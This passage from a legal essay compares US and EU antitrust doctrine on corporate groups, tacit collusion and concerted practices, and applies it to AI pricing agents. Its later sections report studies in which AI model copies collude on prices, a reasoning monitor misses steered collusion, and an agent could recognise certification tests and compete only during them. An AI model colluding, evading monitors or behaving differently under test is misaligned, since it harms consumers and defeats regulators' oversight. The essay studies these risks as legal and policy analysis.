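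The ruling also relied on the companies' shared management. CenterPoint and the other Reliant companies had directors and officers in common, and in 2000 the same man was treasurer of both CenterPoint and the trading company. Wisconsin law attributes to a company what its officers know, so a jury could have found that CenterPoint knew of the scheme even without the argument from *Copperweld*.

Bea stated his rule for wholly owned subsidiaries, but he did not discuss whether it mattered that the parent's share of the trading company had fallen to 83% in January 2001. He also read *Lenox MacLaren* too broadly. He wrote that the Tenth Circuit had accepted Lenox's view that a defendant need only have played a "role" in the group's scheme, but McHugh had expressly declined to decide whether that was enough. The two opinions give a plaintiff a respectable argument for adding up the conduct of related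 companies, but neither court found a company liable on that basis.

### The undertaking as an economic unit

EU law differs from the outset because the treaty's prohibitions apply to undertakings, not legal persons. In *Hydrotherm* (1984), the European Court of Justice had to decide whether a distribution contract qualified for an exemption available only to agreements between two undertakings. A businessman and firms he controlled had all signed on the same side. The Court counted them as one undertaking because the firms had identical interests and he controlled them all, so the signatories on that side could not compete with one another.

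The Court defined an undertaking in that case as an economic unit for the purpose of the agreement in question, even if the unit legally consists of several natural or legal persons. It has repeated the core of this definition ever since. In a 2006 case about Spanish petrol stations, it applied the definition to businesses that had no common owner. A station operator that sells an oil company's fuel as its agent, and bears at most a negligible share of the commercial risk, belongs to the oil company's undertaking for those sales. An operator that bears more of the risk is a separate undertaking.

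In *Viho* (1996), as in *Copperweld*, the unity of related companies was a defence. Parker Pen sold its products in several European countries through wholly owned subsidiaries and told each to sell only in its own territory. Viho, a Dutch office-equipment wholesaler, complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, that this arrangement broke what is now Article 101. The European Court of Justice noted that a team of three directors controlled the subsidiaries' sales, marketing and staff policy. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Viho Europe BV v. Commission*, central control also covered sales targets, cash flow, profit margins, prices and discounts.

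The Court held that the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide how to behave on the market. Parker and its subsidiaries were therefore one economic unit, and Article 101 did not apply to arrangements among them, even if they harmed outsiders. Only the prohibition on abusing a dominant position could apply, and only if Parker was dominant. However, the Commission fined Parker and Herlitz, an independent German distributor, because their contract banned exports. Parker could thus impose on its own subsidiaries a territorial restriction that it could not lawfully agree to with an independent company.

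### Akzo Nobel and decisive influence

The Commission also uses the economic unit to hold parent companies responsible. During the 1990s, producers of choline chloride, a B vitamin used in animal feed, fixed prices and shared out markets. Several of them were subsidiaries of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group. The Commission jointly fined five companies in the group €20.99 million. One was the parent, which had not itself taken part but owned all the shares in the other four, directly or through other subsidiaries.

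The group appealed, and the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009) became the leading decision on when a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's infringement. The Court reasoned that a subsidiary does not act independently if it follows its parent's instructions in all material respects. The two companies are then one undertaking, so the Commission may fine the parent without proving that it was involved in the infringement.

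The test is whether the parent actually exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct, and the power to do so is not enough. A parent that owns 100% of the shares has that power, and the Court presumes that the parent uses it. The Commission therefore has to prove only the shareholding, and the parent must then show that the subsidiary acts independently on the market. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on another cartel case involving Akzo Nobel extends the presumption to parents that own "all or almost all" of a subsidiary. With a smaller holding, the Commission has to prove that the parent exercised decisive influence.

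Akzo Nobel argued that full ownership alone should not create even a presumption. In *Stora* (2000), the European Court of Justice had mentioned other facts as well, such as that the parent had represented the group in dealings with the Commission. The Court answered that these facts were only part of the lower court's reasoning in that case and that the presumption did not depend on them.

Akzo Nobel also argued that only influence over commercial policy in the narrow sense, such as decisions on prices and distribution, should count, and claimed that its subsidiaries largely made those decisions themselves. The Court held that all the economic, organisational and legal links between the companies are relevant and that no list of them can be complete. A parent therefore does not rebut the presumption simply by showing that its subsidiary sets its own prices.

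Parent companies usually struggle to produce enough evidence of their subsidiaries' independence. Before Akzo Nobel's appeal, the Court of First Instance (2007) examined the organisational links between the parent and its subsidiaries and found that they did not rebut the presumption. The New Law Journal reports a similar approach in *Shell Petroleum v. Commission* (2012), where the court added that the presumption is not unlawful merely because it is difficult to rebut.

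The parent in *Akzo Nobel* objected that holding it responsible for its subsidiary's conduct amounted to liability without fault. The Court replied that the economic unit had committed the infringement and that the parent was part of the unit. The strength of this reply depends on the presumption that the parent influenced its subsidiary, since a parent that left its subsidiary alone but cannot prove it will pay for conduct it did not influence. The Commission gave a more practical defence of the presumption, arguing that the group should have to produce the evidence because it has all the information about how it runs itself.

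### Sumal and liability for a parent's infringement

In *Sumal* (2021), the claimant wanted a subsidiary to pay for its parent's infringement. Sumal, a Spanish manufacturer, bought two trucks between 1997 and 1999 from Mercedes Benz Trucks España, a subsidiary of the German company Daimler. In 2016 the Commission found that Daimler and fourteen other truck makers had colluded on prices from 1997 to 2011. Sumal then sued the Spanish subsidiary for €22,204.35 in losses. A commercial court in Barcelona dismissed the claim because the Commission's decision did not mention the subsidiary, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether such a claim was possible.

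The Court of Justice of the European Union held that "undertaking" has the same meaning whether the Commission is imposing a fine or a victim is claiming damages, according to its press release on the judgment, *The victim of an infringement of EU competition law* (2021). If one company in an economic unit infringes Article 101, all the companies that made up the unit at the time are liable together.

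The claimant has to prove that the parent and the subsidiary have economic, organisational and legal ties, as in *Akzo Nobel*, and that the subsidiary's business has a specific connection to the subject of the infringement. Sumal therefore had to show, in principle, that the cartel concerned the same products the Spanish subsidiary sold.

If no connection to the infringement were required, a group's hotel business could be liable for a cartel among its truck makers. Chilling Competition's *Of undertakings, legal entities and groups of companies* (2021), a commentary on the judgment, notes that the Court used conglomerates to explain how one group can contain several economic units. In *The Sumal-judgement*, the law firm Bird & Bird treats as new the idea that one company can belong to several units at once, depending on the activity in question. But the idea was arguably already in *Hydrotherm*,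 which defined the unit by reference to a particular agreement.

The subsidiary must be able to defend itself, especially by disputing that it belongs to the same undertaking as its parent. It can also dispute the infringement, unless the Commission has already found that the parent infringed Article 101.

The Court also ruled that national law may not limit this kind of liability to companies that control the infringer. Such a limit would defeat every claim like Sumal's, since a subsidiary does not control its parent. The companies still count as one unit because of the parent's influence, but the defendant no longer has to be the company that exercises it.

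*The Theory of Economic Unit and the ‘Downward’ Liability of Subsidiaries* (2022), a note on *Sumal*, opposes holding subsidiaries liable for their parents' infringements. A subsidiary usually cannot keep its parent out of a cartel, and paying the damages may hurt creditors who had nothing to do with the infringement. But the rule lets victims sue a local company in their own courts, and it requires a link to the infringement, which limits claims to subsidiaries in the line of business that the cartel affected.

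### The two systems compared

The four main decisions differ in whom they make liable and for what.

| Decision | What the claimant or authority must show | Who can be liable | Whether an agreement among the related companies matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lenox MacLaren* (US, monopolization) | The enterprise as a whole committed the offence, and the defendant took part | Each related company that took part; the necessary degree is unsettled | No; wholly owned companies in one group cannot conspire with each other |
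| *Arandell* (US, conspiracy with outsiders) | The group conspired with outside companies, and the subsidiary's own acts furthered the scheme | A wholly owned subsidiary, for harm caused by its own acts | No, but an agreement with the outside companies is essential |
| *Akzo Nobel* (EU, parent) | The subsidiary infringed the rules, and the parent had decisive influence, which the Court presumes from full ownership | The parent, jointly with the subsidiary, even if it did not take part | No |
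| *Sumal* (EU, subsidiary) | The parent infringed the rules, the companies have close ties, and the subsidiary's business is connected to the infringement | The subsidiary, even if the Commission's decision did not name it | No |

US courts are more willing than European ones to treat full ownership as conclusive proof that a parent and its subsidiary are a single entity, but they attach less liability to that finding. Akzo Nobel was allowed to try to prove that its subsidiaries were independent, but such evidence makes no difference under *Copperweld*. A US plaintiff must still show that each company did something to further the scheme, while a European parent may have to pay even if it did nothing. *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case*, a comment by the law firm Constantine Cannon, contrasts the European rule with the American principle that a parent is presumed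 to be separate from its subsidiaries and not liable for their acts.

Courts in both systems can therefore attribute conduct or liability to several legal persons without proof of an agreement among them. In all four decisions, however, they relied on one company's ownership of another and the resulting control. The Spanish petrol stations show that EU law does not always require ownership, but an agent that sells on an oil company's behalf and at the company's risk is still subject to its direction. Even in *Hydrotherm*, where the Court mentioned identical interests, one man controlled the firms. None of these decisions would allow a court to combine independent businesses merely because they wanted the same thing or behaved in the same way. To apply the decisions to copies of an AI model, a court would have to identify someone with decisive influence over the copies.

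The decisions also concern responsibility for conduct, not ownership of property. A parent that has to pay its subsidiary's fine does not become the owner of the subsidiary's assets. The closest that any of these cases comes to an asset cap is the limit on fines in *Akzo Nobel*. An EU regulation forbids the Commission to fine an undertaking more than 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. The companies complained that the €20.99 million fine exceeded a tenth of one subsidiary's turnover, but the Court of First Instance dismissed the complaint. The whole group's turnover was €13 billion, which would allow a fine of up to €1.3 billion. Combining the companies' turnover raised the limit on what the Commission could take from them, whereas combining holdings under an asset cap would reduce what each member of the group could own. The legislature had also written the limit for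 undertakings, so the Court did not have to extend a rule about individual companies to cover a group.

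## Parallel conduct without agreement in US law

Companies that agree to fix prices usually hide the agreement, so a court applying Section 1 often has to infer it from how they behaved. This is difficult because tacit collusion, which US courts generally treat as lawful, can produce the same prices as a cartel.

### How sellers keep prices high without agreeing

Suppose that two sellers each choose a high or a low price every month. Their monthly profits depend on both choices:

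| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 5, B earns 90 |
| A charges the low price | A earns 90, B earns 5 | A earns 20, B earns 20 |

If they competed for only one month, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did. It would earn 90 instead of 50 if the other charged the high price, and 20 instead of 5 if the other charged the low price. Both would therefore charge the low price and earn 20, although both could have earned 50 by charging the high price.

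Over many months, each seller also has to consider how the other will respond. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price permanently, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. A seller that undercuts gains 40 in the first month but loses 30 in every later month, when it earns 20 instead of 50.

Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how much the seller cares about future profits. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one unit of profit next month. Keeping the high price permanently is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 90 now and 20 in every later month, or 90 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is therefore at least as good if

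50/(1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 20δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 50 ≥ 90 − 70δ, and so

δ ≥ (90 − 50)/(90 − 20) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

Two sellers who are at least this patient can keep the price high without promising each other anything, if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Retaliation is credible because a seller whose rival charges the low price earns 20 by matching it and only 5 by keeping its own price high.

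Fast retaliation makes collusion easier. A seller that values next year's profit at half of this year's has an annual discount factor of 0.5, which is too low to sustain collusion if prices change only once a year. If its rival can respond within a month, the same discount rate is a monthly factor of about 0.94.

The number of sellers matters too. Donald Turner, a law professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, compared a market of one hundred equal sellers with a market of three. If one of the hundred cuts its price and doubles its sales, it takes about 1% of each rival's business, and the rivals may not react. If one of the three does the same, each rival loses half its sales and is almost certain to respond.

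Two patient sellers might also charge the low price every month, so patience alone does not produce collusion. Sethi writes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a 2026 law review article, that colluding firms must settle on terms, deter cheating and keep newcomers out. Sellers who never talk may find it hard to settle on one of many possible high prices. They may also mistake an ordinary fluctuation for cheating and start a price war.

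Gas stations avoid most of these difficulties because they display their prices on large signs. In *White v. R.M. Packer* (2011), customers accused four of the nine stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts, of fixing prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit attributed the similar prices to the stations' ability to see and respond to one another's prices. A station that raised its price first took little risk, because the others would probably follow. The court agreed with the stations that expecting them to stop posting their prices would be absurd.

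The calculation for the two sellers assumes that each wants the profit for itself. If the sellers were two copies of an AI model with a shared goal, only their combined profit would matter, which is 100 if both charge the high price, 95 if one undercuts the other, and 40 if both charge the low price. Neither copy would have a reason to undercut, however little it valued future profit. They would set prices like two shops with one owner and would not need the threat of retaliation that sustains tacit collusion.

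### From Interstate Circuit to Text Messaging

The Supreme Court took a broad view of agreement in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). Interstate Circuit controlled the cinemas that showed new films first in several Texas cities. It told the film distributors by letter that, to keep its business, they had to make the cinemas that showed films later charge more for admission. The letter named all its recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demand. None had a reason to comply alone, but each stood to gain if all did. The Court held that the distributors had conspired, whether or not they had communicated with one another, because they took part in a plan knowing that it called for joint action.

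In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Court inferred a conspiracy from evidence that was even less direct. Three companies with about 90% of the cigarette market had changed their list prices only seven times between 1928 and 1943, each time identically, and had raised them while costs were falling. Critics have called this evidence barely sufficient. It shows that the companies were not competing on price, but they might have done the same without an agreement if they understood one another.

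The Court was more cautious in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). Several distributors refused to license new films to a suburban cinema. Downtown cinemas drew larger audiences, so each distributor had a good reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. The Court held that parallel behaviour does not conclusively establish agreement, and added that conscious parallelism "has not yet read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely".

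These distributors were not even colluding tacitly, because their decisions did not depend on one another. By contrast, a cigarette maker that raised its price while its costs were falling probably expected its rivals to follow. The forty AI copies that bought computing capacity in the same week would resemble the distributors if they had read the same news and separately drawn the same conclusion, but they would be closer to the cigarette makers if each bought because it predicted that the others would.

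Later decisions made it harder to prove an agreement from behaviour. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to undercut them. The Court held that conduct equally consistent with lawful competition and with conspiracy does not, by itself, support an inference of conspiracy. To get to trial, a plaintiff therefore needs evidence that points towards an agreement.

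In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Court described conscious parallelism as a process, "not in itself unlawful", through which firms in a concentrated market might in effect share monopoly power. The Court doubted that the process works well, because firms must rely on imprecise, easily misread price signals. It compared their task to a minuet that is very hard to compose and perform.

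*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied similar reasoning at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed not to enter one another's territories. The Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough because separate companies may respond the same way to the same market. But it repeated its earlier statement that an agreement may be tacit.

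*In re Text Messaging* (2015) shows how much a plaintiff may have to prove. In 2010, Judge Richard Posner let a price-fixing claim against mobile phone carriers go forward. After the parties gathered their evidence, he wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion upholding judgment for the carriers. He observed that competitors in concentrated markets "watch each other like hawks" and can follow a price leader without an actual agreement.

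US law thus recognises tacit agreements but tolerates tacit collusion. Fisher, in *Cleaning and Sharpening Our Antitrust Tools for the Age of AI*, explains that a tacit agreement is an unspoken agreement that satisfies Section 1, whereas tacit collusion has the effects of an agreement but may not amount to one. The labels do not help a court distinguish the two, because in both, firms understand one another and act on that understanding.

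### Plus factors

In practice, courts look for plus factors, meaning evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. There is no complete list, and no single factor is essential. The main ones are:

- Communication among competitors, especially in private and about future prices. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), an estate agent in Washington, D.C., announced at a private dinner for competitors that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7% whatever they did. Several of them followed, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of a conspiracy.
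- Exchanges of business information. Current details about individual firms are more suspicious than past averages for a whole industry, because they help firms to detect cheating.
- An invitation to act together, like Interstate Circuit's letter.
- Action against self-interest, meaning conduct that would have been unprofitable for a firm acting alone.
- Market conditions that favour collusion, such as few sellers, similar products and visible prices. These are weak evidence because they favour tacit collusion as much as agreement.

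Courts consider whether a firm acted against its self-interest to help distinguish agreement from independent choice. If the firm's conduct would have lost it money without its competitors' cooperation, it probably had some assurance about what they would do. A film distributor that met Interstate Circuit's demand alone would have gained nothing, so its compliance suggested that it was counting on the others to comply too.

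This comparison works poorly for prices in a market with few sellers. In the example of the two sellers, a seller that expects retaliation may charge the high price entirely in its own interest, because it would earn 50 every month instead of 90 once and 20 each month after that. The high price seems irrational if the rival's price is assumed to be fixed, since undercutting would then earn 90 instead of 50.

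The Third Circuit recognised in *Flat Glass* (2004) that evidence of action against self-interest may show only that the sellers depend on one another. It gave more weight to signs of a traditional conspiracy, in which competitors exchange assurances. Action against self-interest should be more informative if it would have been unprofitable even for a seller that correctly anticipated its rivals' reactions. An example might be a large price rise that the seller could not quickly reverse if nobody followed.

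Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, describes what he calls a paradox of proof. The easier it is for firms to coordinate by watching one another, the less they need to risk talking. Strong evidence that a market is suited to collusion can therefore weaken the inference that its firms made an agreement. The agreement requirement may be hardest to satisfy in the markets where prices are furthest above the competitive level.

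### Turner, Posner and Kaplow

Academics have argued for decades over whether tacit collusion should count as an agreement. In 1962 Turner accepted that the word "agreement" could cover it, since people can agree through actions as well as words, and sellers that raise their prices in turn may understand each other perfectly well. But he objected that no court could write a workable order forbidding tacit collusion.

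Turner argued that a seller in a concentrated market behaves just as rationally as one in a competitive market. Both set the most profitable price given all the facts, which in a concentrated market include rivals' probable reactions. A judge could not sensibly order a company to ignore those reactions, or forbid it to publish its prices, which customers also need. The remaining option would be for the judge to set the company's prices, which courts are badly equipped to do.

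Posner, then a law professor, replied in 1969 that tacit collusion has all the elements of an agreement. He compared it to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for the return of a lost dog. Anyone who returns the dog accepts the offer, even if they have never spoken to the owner. Similarly, a seller that restricts its output offers to cooperate, and its rivals accept by restricting theirs. He thought the ordinary penalties for price fixing could deter tacit collusion because sellers choose to engage in it.

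Damages and fines would avoid the need for a detailed order, but a company would still have to know which prices were lawful. *AI and Interdependent Pricing* (Davis and Reddy, 2020) points out that Posner himself changed his mind. In *Text Messaging* he reasoned, much as Turner had, that if tacit collusion were illegal, a seller in a concentrated market would not know what it could safely charge, and antitrust law might turn into the kind of price regulation once common for public utilities.

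Kaplow has since revived the case for Posner's original position. He argues that high prices harm buyers equally however the sellers achieved them. By requiring an agreement, the law makes courts search for communications that may have little to do with the harm. Davis and Reddy note that Kaplow regards his policy conclusion as "quite tentative". His criticism shows that the agreement requirement is a poor measure of economic harm, but a judge who finds harm but no communication still has to decide what to prohibit.

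According to Fisher, courts have compromised by inferring a tacit agreement only when the defendants have done something that a court order could stop, such as communicating or sharing information.

The Justice Department's case against several airlines, settled in 1994, illustrates this approach. The airlines used a shared database to announce fare increases before they took effect. Codes attached to the fares linked proposals on different routes in ways that competitors could understand but passengers could not. An airline could postpone an increase if others did not match it. The airlines argued that they were merely responding to one another's prices and that advance notice benefited passengers, but passengers could not buy tickets at the proposed fares. The settlement prohibited the coded messages and most advance announcements of increases, but did not set fares.

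### Whether AI weakens the case for tolerance

Permitting tacit collusion does little damage if it rarely succeeds. Davis and Reddy argue that antitrust law has relied on this reasoning, for example by treating mergers as a concern mainly in markets with few firms, on the assumption that large numbers of firms cannot coordinate. AI might make coordination possible even in markets with many firms.

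*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper by computer scientists, makes this argument more forcefully. It claims that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that it is difficult, unstable and prone to error among humans. The paper argues that AI agents do not fit this assumption and so should not be held to the standard for human executives.

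To support this claim, the researchers had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices against each other for 300 rounds in a simulated market. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. When told only to maximise profit, the copies charged $1.67 on average and earned about 44% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. When told to avoid collusion, they charged more, $1.90 on average, but their profits fell.

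The paper infers collusion from profits above the competitive level, but a model may also charge too much by mistake. When the researchers presented the task as an abstract mathematical problem, the average price rose to $2.83. This was so far above the monopoly price that the copies earned less than they would have by competing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instructions may fail to keep prices competitive than that the copies learned to cooperate.

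The researchers also altered the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This let them shift its profits from near the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. Yet when another model read its written reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion, the average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. If this holds more generally, a plaintiff could learn little about an agent's conduct from the reasons it writes down.

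Turner objected that a court could not order companies to stop colluding tacitly, and that objection holds even if AI makes tacit collusion easy. The Supreme Court compared tacit collusion to a minuet in *Brooke Group*, where it was considering whether a cigarette maker could plausibly expect to recover the losses from a price war through later tacit collusion. The comparison therefore does not show that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult. Easier collusion makes that tolerance more harmful, but does not by itself give courts a remedy.

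Sethi argues that the law permits tacit collusion because courts cannot reliably tell it from independent behaviour and cannot prohibit it without also discouraging useful conduct. In Sethi's view, pricing software avoids both problems, because experts can read its rules or test it in a simulated market, and a court can order its owner to remove or retrain it. Sethi cites Project Nessie, an Amazon program that allegedly raised prices when it predicted that rivals would follow. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which sued under the FTC Act, Amazon switched the program on and off at least eight times, so it could presumably comply with an order to switch it off.

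Fisher makes a similar argument about competitors that share a pricing program, since a court could order them to stop using it. But Fisher concedes that the problem is more complicated when separate algorithms learn to collude.

A court would also have to decide which features of the software are objectionable. Sethi regards a rule that sets a price at 0.998 times a rival's price as an unambiguous example of collusive logic. Yet this rule undercuts the rival, as competing sellers often do, and is harmful only in combination with certain other strategies. In one case, a bookseller on Amazon used almost the same rule while its rival automatically charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. The two rules together drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million, which is unlikely to have profited either seller. Sethi accepts elsewhere that watching a rival's prices to respond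 aggressively is the essence of competition.

For software that learns its own strategy, Sethi proposes a better test. Experts would run a copy of the program, make its simulated rival cut its price, and see whether the program retaliates for a time and then returns to the high price. If it does, a court could limit the program's memory, because a seller that knows nothing of its rivals' past prices cannot punish them for undercutting. But Sethi would still let the program respond to current or recent prices, and in the two-seller example that may be enough to sustain collusion. Suppose one seller copies whatever the other charged last month. If the other undercuts for one month and then returns to the high price, it gains 40 in the first month but loses 45 in the next, so a discount factor of about 0.89 is enough to deter the undercutting.

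An effective order would therefore have to stop the program from reacting even to recent prices, which is close to the order that Turner thought impossible. Unlike a human manager, software could obey such an order, so Turner's argument is weaker when applied to AI. But the program would also be unable to cut its price in response to a rival's cut, so customers could lose some ordinary competition along with the collusion.

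The position paper proposes certification instead. Before using a reasoning agent to make market decisions, a firm would have to show in tests that the agent prices competitively against a variety of opponents. Changing the agent's instructions or retraining it would void the certificate. Regulators would choose the costs and demand in the tests, so they would know the competitive price there. They would not have to set any real price.

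The scheme depends on the agent behaving the same way after certification. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* acknowledges that an agent might recognise a test and compete only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during inspections. Checking its behaviour afterwards would be difficult because, as the paper also accepts, nobody can measure the extent of collusion in a real market where demand is unknown. A legislature would have to create such a licensing system, since a court could not do so by reinterpreting "agreement" in a private lawsuit. The duty to obtain a certificate would then apply whether or not anyone had agreed.

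## Concerted practices in EU law

A European authority can prove a concerted practice without showing that competitors reached an agreement, but it must show more than similar behaviour. The European Court of Justice developed the concept in cases about manufacturers and later applied it to travel agencies that shared a booking system.

### Dyestuffs, Suiker Unie and Wood Pulp

Between 1964 and 1967, dyestuffs prices rose three times across most of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. About ten producers supplied 80% of the market. In January 1964 the Swiss company Ciba raised its Italian prices by 15%, and the other producers in Italy followed within two or three days. The German company BASF announced the second increase in October 1964, other producers made similar announcements over the following weeks, and the new prices took effect on 1 January 1965. In August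 1967 nearly all the producers met in Basel, where Geigy, another Swiss company, said it would charge 8% more from 16 October. Most of the others then announced increases from the same date.

The Commission fined ten producers, which argued that they had only followed price leaders. Profits were falling throughout the industry, so any producer that raised its prices could expect the rest to follow. In the European Court of Justice's *SA française des matières colorantes (Francolor) v Commission of the European Communities* (1972), the French producer Francolor added that it had its own reason to match its competitors, because a price freeze had made selling in France difficult.

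The Court upheld the Commission's finding of a concerted practice. In its judgment on the appeal by ICI, a British producer, it defined a concerted practice as practical cooperation that knowingly replaces the risks of competition. Parallel behaviour alone does not meet this definition, but it can be strong evidence of a concerted practice if it leads to conditions that are abnormal for the market, given the products and the number and size of the sellers. The University of Wrocław's *Antitrust Cases* reproduces much of the judgment.

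The Court considered the dyestuffs price increases abnormal. There were enough large producers that some might have kept their prices down to win customers. Each sold more than a thousand dyes, their costs differed, and price levels varied among five national markets. The Court found it hard to believe that the producers would all raise the prices of the same products in the same countries at the same time without coordinating. They had also announced the later increases in advance, which removed their uncertainty about what the others would do.

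This reasoning is more convincing for 1967, when competitors discussed future prices at a meeting, than for 1964, when Ciba announced its increase and applied it at once, as a price leader would. As support for its conclusion, the Court also noted that the producers had abandoned the 1965 increase in Italy after the main Italian producer refused to join, but sellers that were only following one another would have backed down too.

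The European Court of Justice's *Suiker Unie and Others v Commission* (1975) concerned sugar producers accused of concerted practices to protect national markets. The Court held that a concerted practice can exist even if the competitors have not worked out a plan, because each business must decide independently how to behave on the market. A business may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors are doing or are likely to do, but it may not contact them, directly or indirectly, with the object or effect of influencing their conduct or revealing its own intentions. For example, a seller may read a rival's price list and match it, but may not telephone the rival to discuss next month's prices.

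In *Wood Pulp II* (1993), the Court limited the use of parallel prices as evidence. The Commission had maintained that producers charging the same price for the same product in the same region and quarter must in principle have colluded. The Court held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is "the only plausible explanation" for it (quoted in the blog Economics for Business, 2013).

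The pulp producers announced their prices to customers before each quarter, and the news spread quickly through the trade press and through buyers who dealt with several producers. After consulting economic experts, the Court found that these features of the market could explain the similar prices. Paper makers wanted early announcements to plan their costs. The Court also held that announcing a price to customers did not in itself reduce a producer's uncertainty about its competitors, because the producer could not yet be sure what they would charge.

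*Wood Pulp II* is difficult to reconcile with *Dyestuffs*, where the Court treated advance announcements as a way of removing uncertainty. One difference is that the pulp announcements were obviously useful to customers. The dyestuffs producers had also met in Basel, at least before the last increase. After *Wood Pulp II*, an authority that has only evidence of parallel prices must rule out innocent explanations, so its task is about as hard as an American plaintiff's under *Matsushita*.

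### Contact and its presumed effect

A concerted practice has three elements: businesses must concert with each other, they must then act on the market, and the concerting must have caused that conduct. The causal link would often be impossible to prove directly, because nobody can observe what a company would have charged if it had never spoken to its competitors.

The Court largely removed this difficulty in *Commission v Anic* (1999), a case about producers of polypropylene, a plastic. From the late 1970s to 1983, the producers met regularly in secret, twice a month from 1981, to set target prices and share out sales. The Court held that, unless they prove otherwise, companies that concert with each other and remain active on the market are presumed to take account of what they have learned from their competitors, especially if they meet regularly over a long period.

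The presumption is reasonable, since a manager who knows a rival's plans can hardly ignore them when setting prices. It also makes merely attending a meeting risky. The Commission fined Hüls, a German company in the same cartel, 2.75 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro). Hüls claimed that as a small producer it could not risk staying away from the meetings, but the Court of First Instance answered that it could have reported them to the Commission.

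In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court extended the presumption to a single exchange. Five Dutch mobile operators met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. The Court held that the number of meetings matters less than whether the contact allowed the participants to take account of each other's plans. One meeting may be enough to coordinate a single change, such as a cut in commissions on a particular date. If the object of the contact was to restrict competition, the authority doesn't have to show that consumers paid more.

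### Eturas

The companies in all these cases could have contacted each other directly. In *Eturas* (2016), the only proven messages came from the company that ran their booking system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment.

Eturas, a Lithuanian company, licensed the E-TURAS system to travel agencies for use on their websites. The licence did not allow Eturas to change the agencies' prices. On 25 August 2009 its director sent at least one agency an e-mail entitled "Vote", asking whether online discounts should fall from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, shortly after noon, Eturas sent a message to at least two agencies through the system's internal mailbox. Citing the agencies' wishes, it announced that the system would cap online discounts at 3% from 2 pm, and said this would protect their commissions and "normalise the conditions of competition". Eturas then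 changed the software. Agencies could still offer more than 3%, but only with extra technical steps.

After one agency reported the practice, Lithuania's Competition Council decided in 2012 that 30 agencies had engaged in a concerted practice and that Eturas had facilitated it. The fines totalled 5 million litas, and the agency that reported the practice paid nothing. The Council reasoned that every agency that kept using the system without objecting could assume that the others would also limit their discounts, so the agencies did not need to meet.

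The agencies replied that they were not responsible for what Eturas had done unilaterally. Some said they had never read the message because the system brought in very little of their revenue. They said they had kept using it because there was no alternative and building their own would have cost too much. Some said they had made no sales through it during the period in question. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the agencies could be liable merely because Eturas had sent the message and changed the software.

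The Court held that an agency's liability depended mainly on whether it knew of the message. National law governs how a court establishes that knowledge, but the presumption of innocence prevents a court from inferring it solely from the fact that the message was sent. A court may presume that an agency knew if other objective and consistent evidence supports this, which might include the 3% discount that eight agencies' websites advertised after the message. The agency must then have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that it did not receive the message or had not looked at that part of the system.

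An agency that knew of the message and did not object could be regarded as having tacitly agreed to the cap. The Court's reasoning was similar to its earlier holding that a company that sits silently through a cartel meeting encourages the infringement and makes it harder to discover. If an agency did not know of the message, the technical cap alone was not enough to prove that it participated, and other evidence had to show that it had tacitly agreed.

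An agency that did know could still escape liability in several ways:

- It could publicly distance itself from the cap. This ordinarily means telling the other participants, but an agency could not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection to the administrator could suffice.
- It could report the cap to the authorities.
- It could produce other evidence, such as proof that it had systematically given discounts above 3%. This would rebut the presumption that the message had influenced its conduct.

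The ruling gives a company some reason not to read its messages, since an agency that ignored its mailbox was in a better position than one that opened the notice and did nothing. The alternative would have been to punish agencies for a cap they did not know about. The Lithuanian court applied the guidance to the individual agencies later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017).

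The agencies' argument that Eturas had acted unilaterally can succeed in other circumstances. The drug maker Bayer had cut its deliveries of a heart medicine to French and Spanish wholesalers, which were reselling it in Britain, where prices were much higher. The Commission claimed that the wholesalers had tacitly accepted an export ban by continuing to buy from Bayer. In 2004 the European Court of Justice disagreed, in a judgment also included in the University of Wrocław collection. It held that a policy one company can carry out alone is not an agreement, and that tacit acceptance requires at least an implied invitation to pursue the goal together. Bayer did not need the wholesalers' cooperation, whereas the message from Eturas presented the cap as something the agencies wanted, and the cap worked only as long as they did not bypass it.

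### VM Remonts and outside service providers

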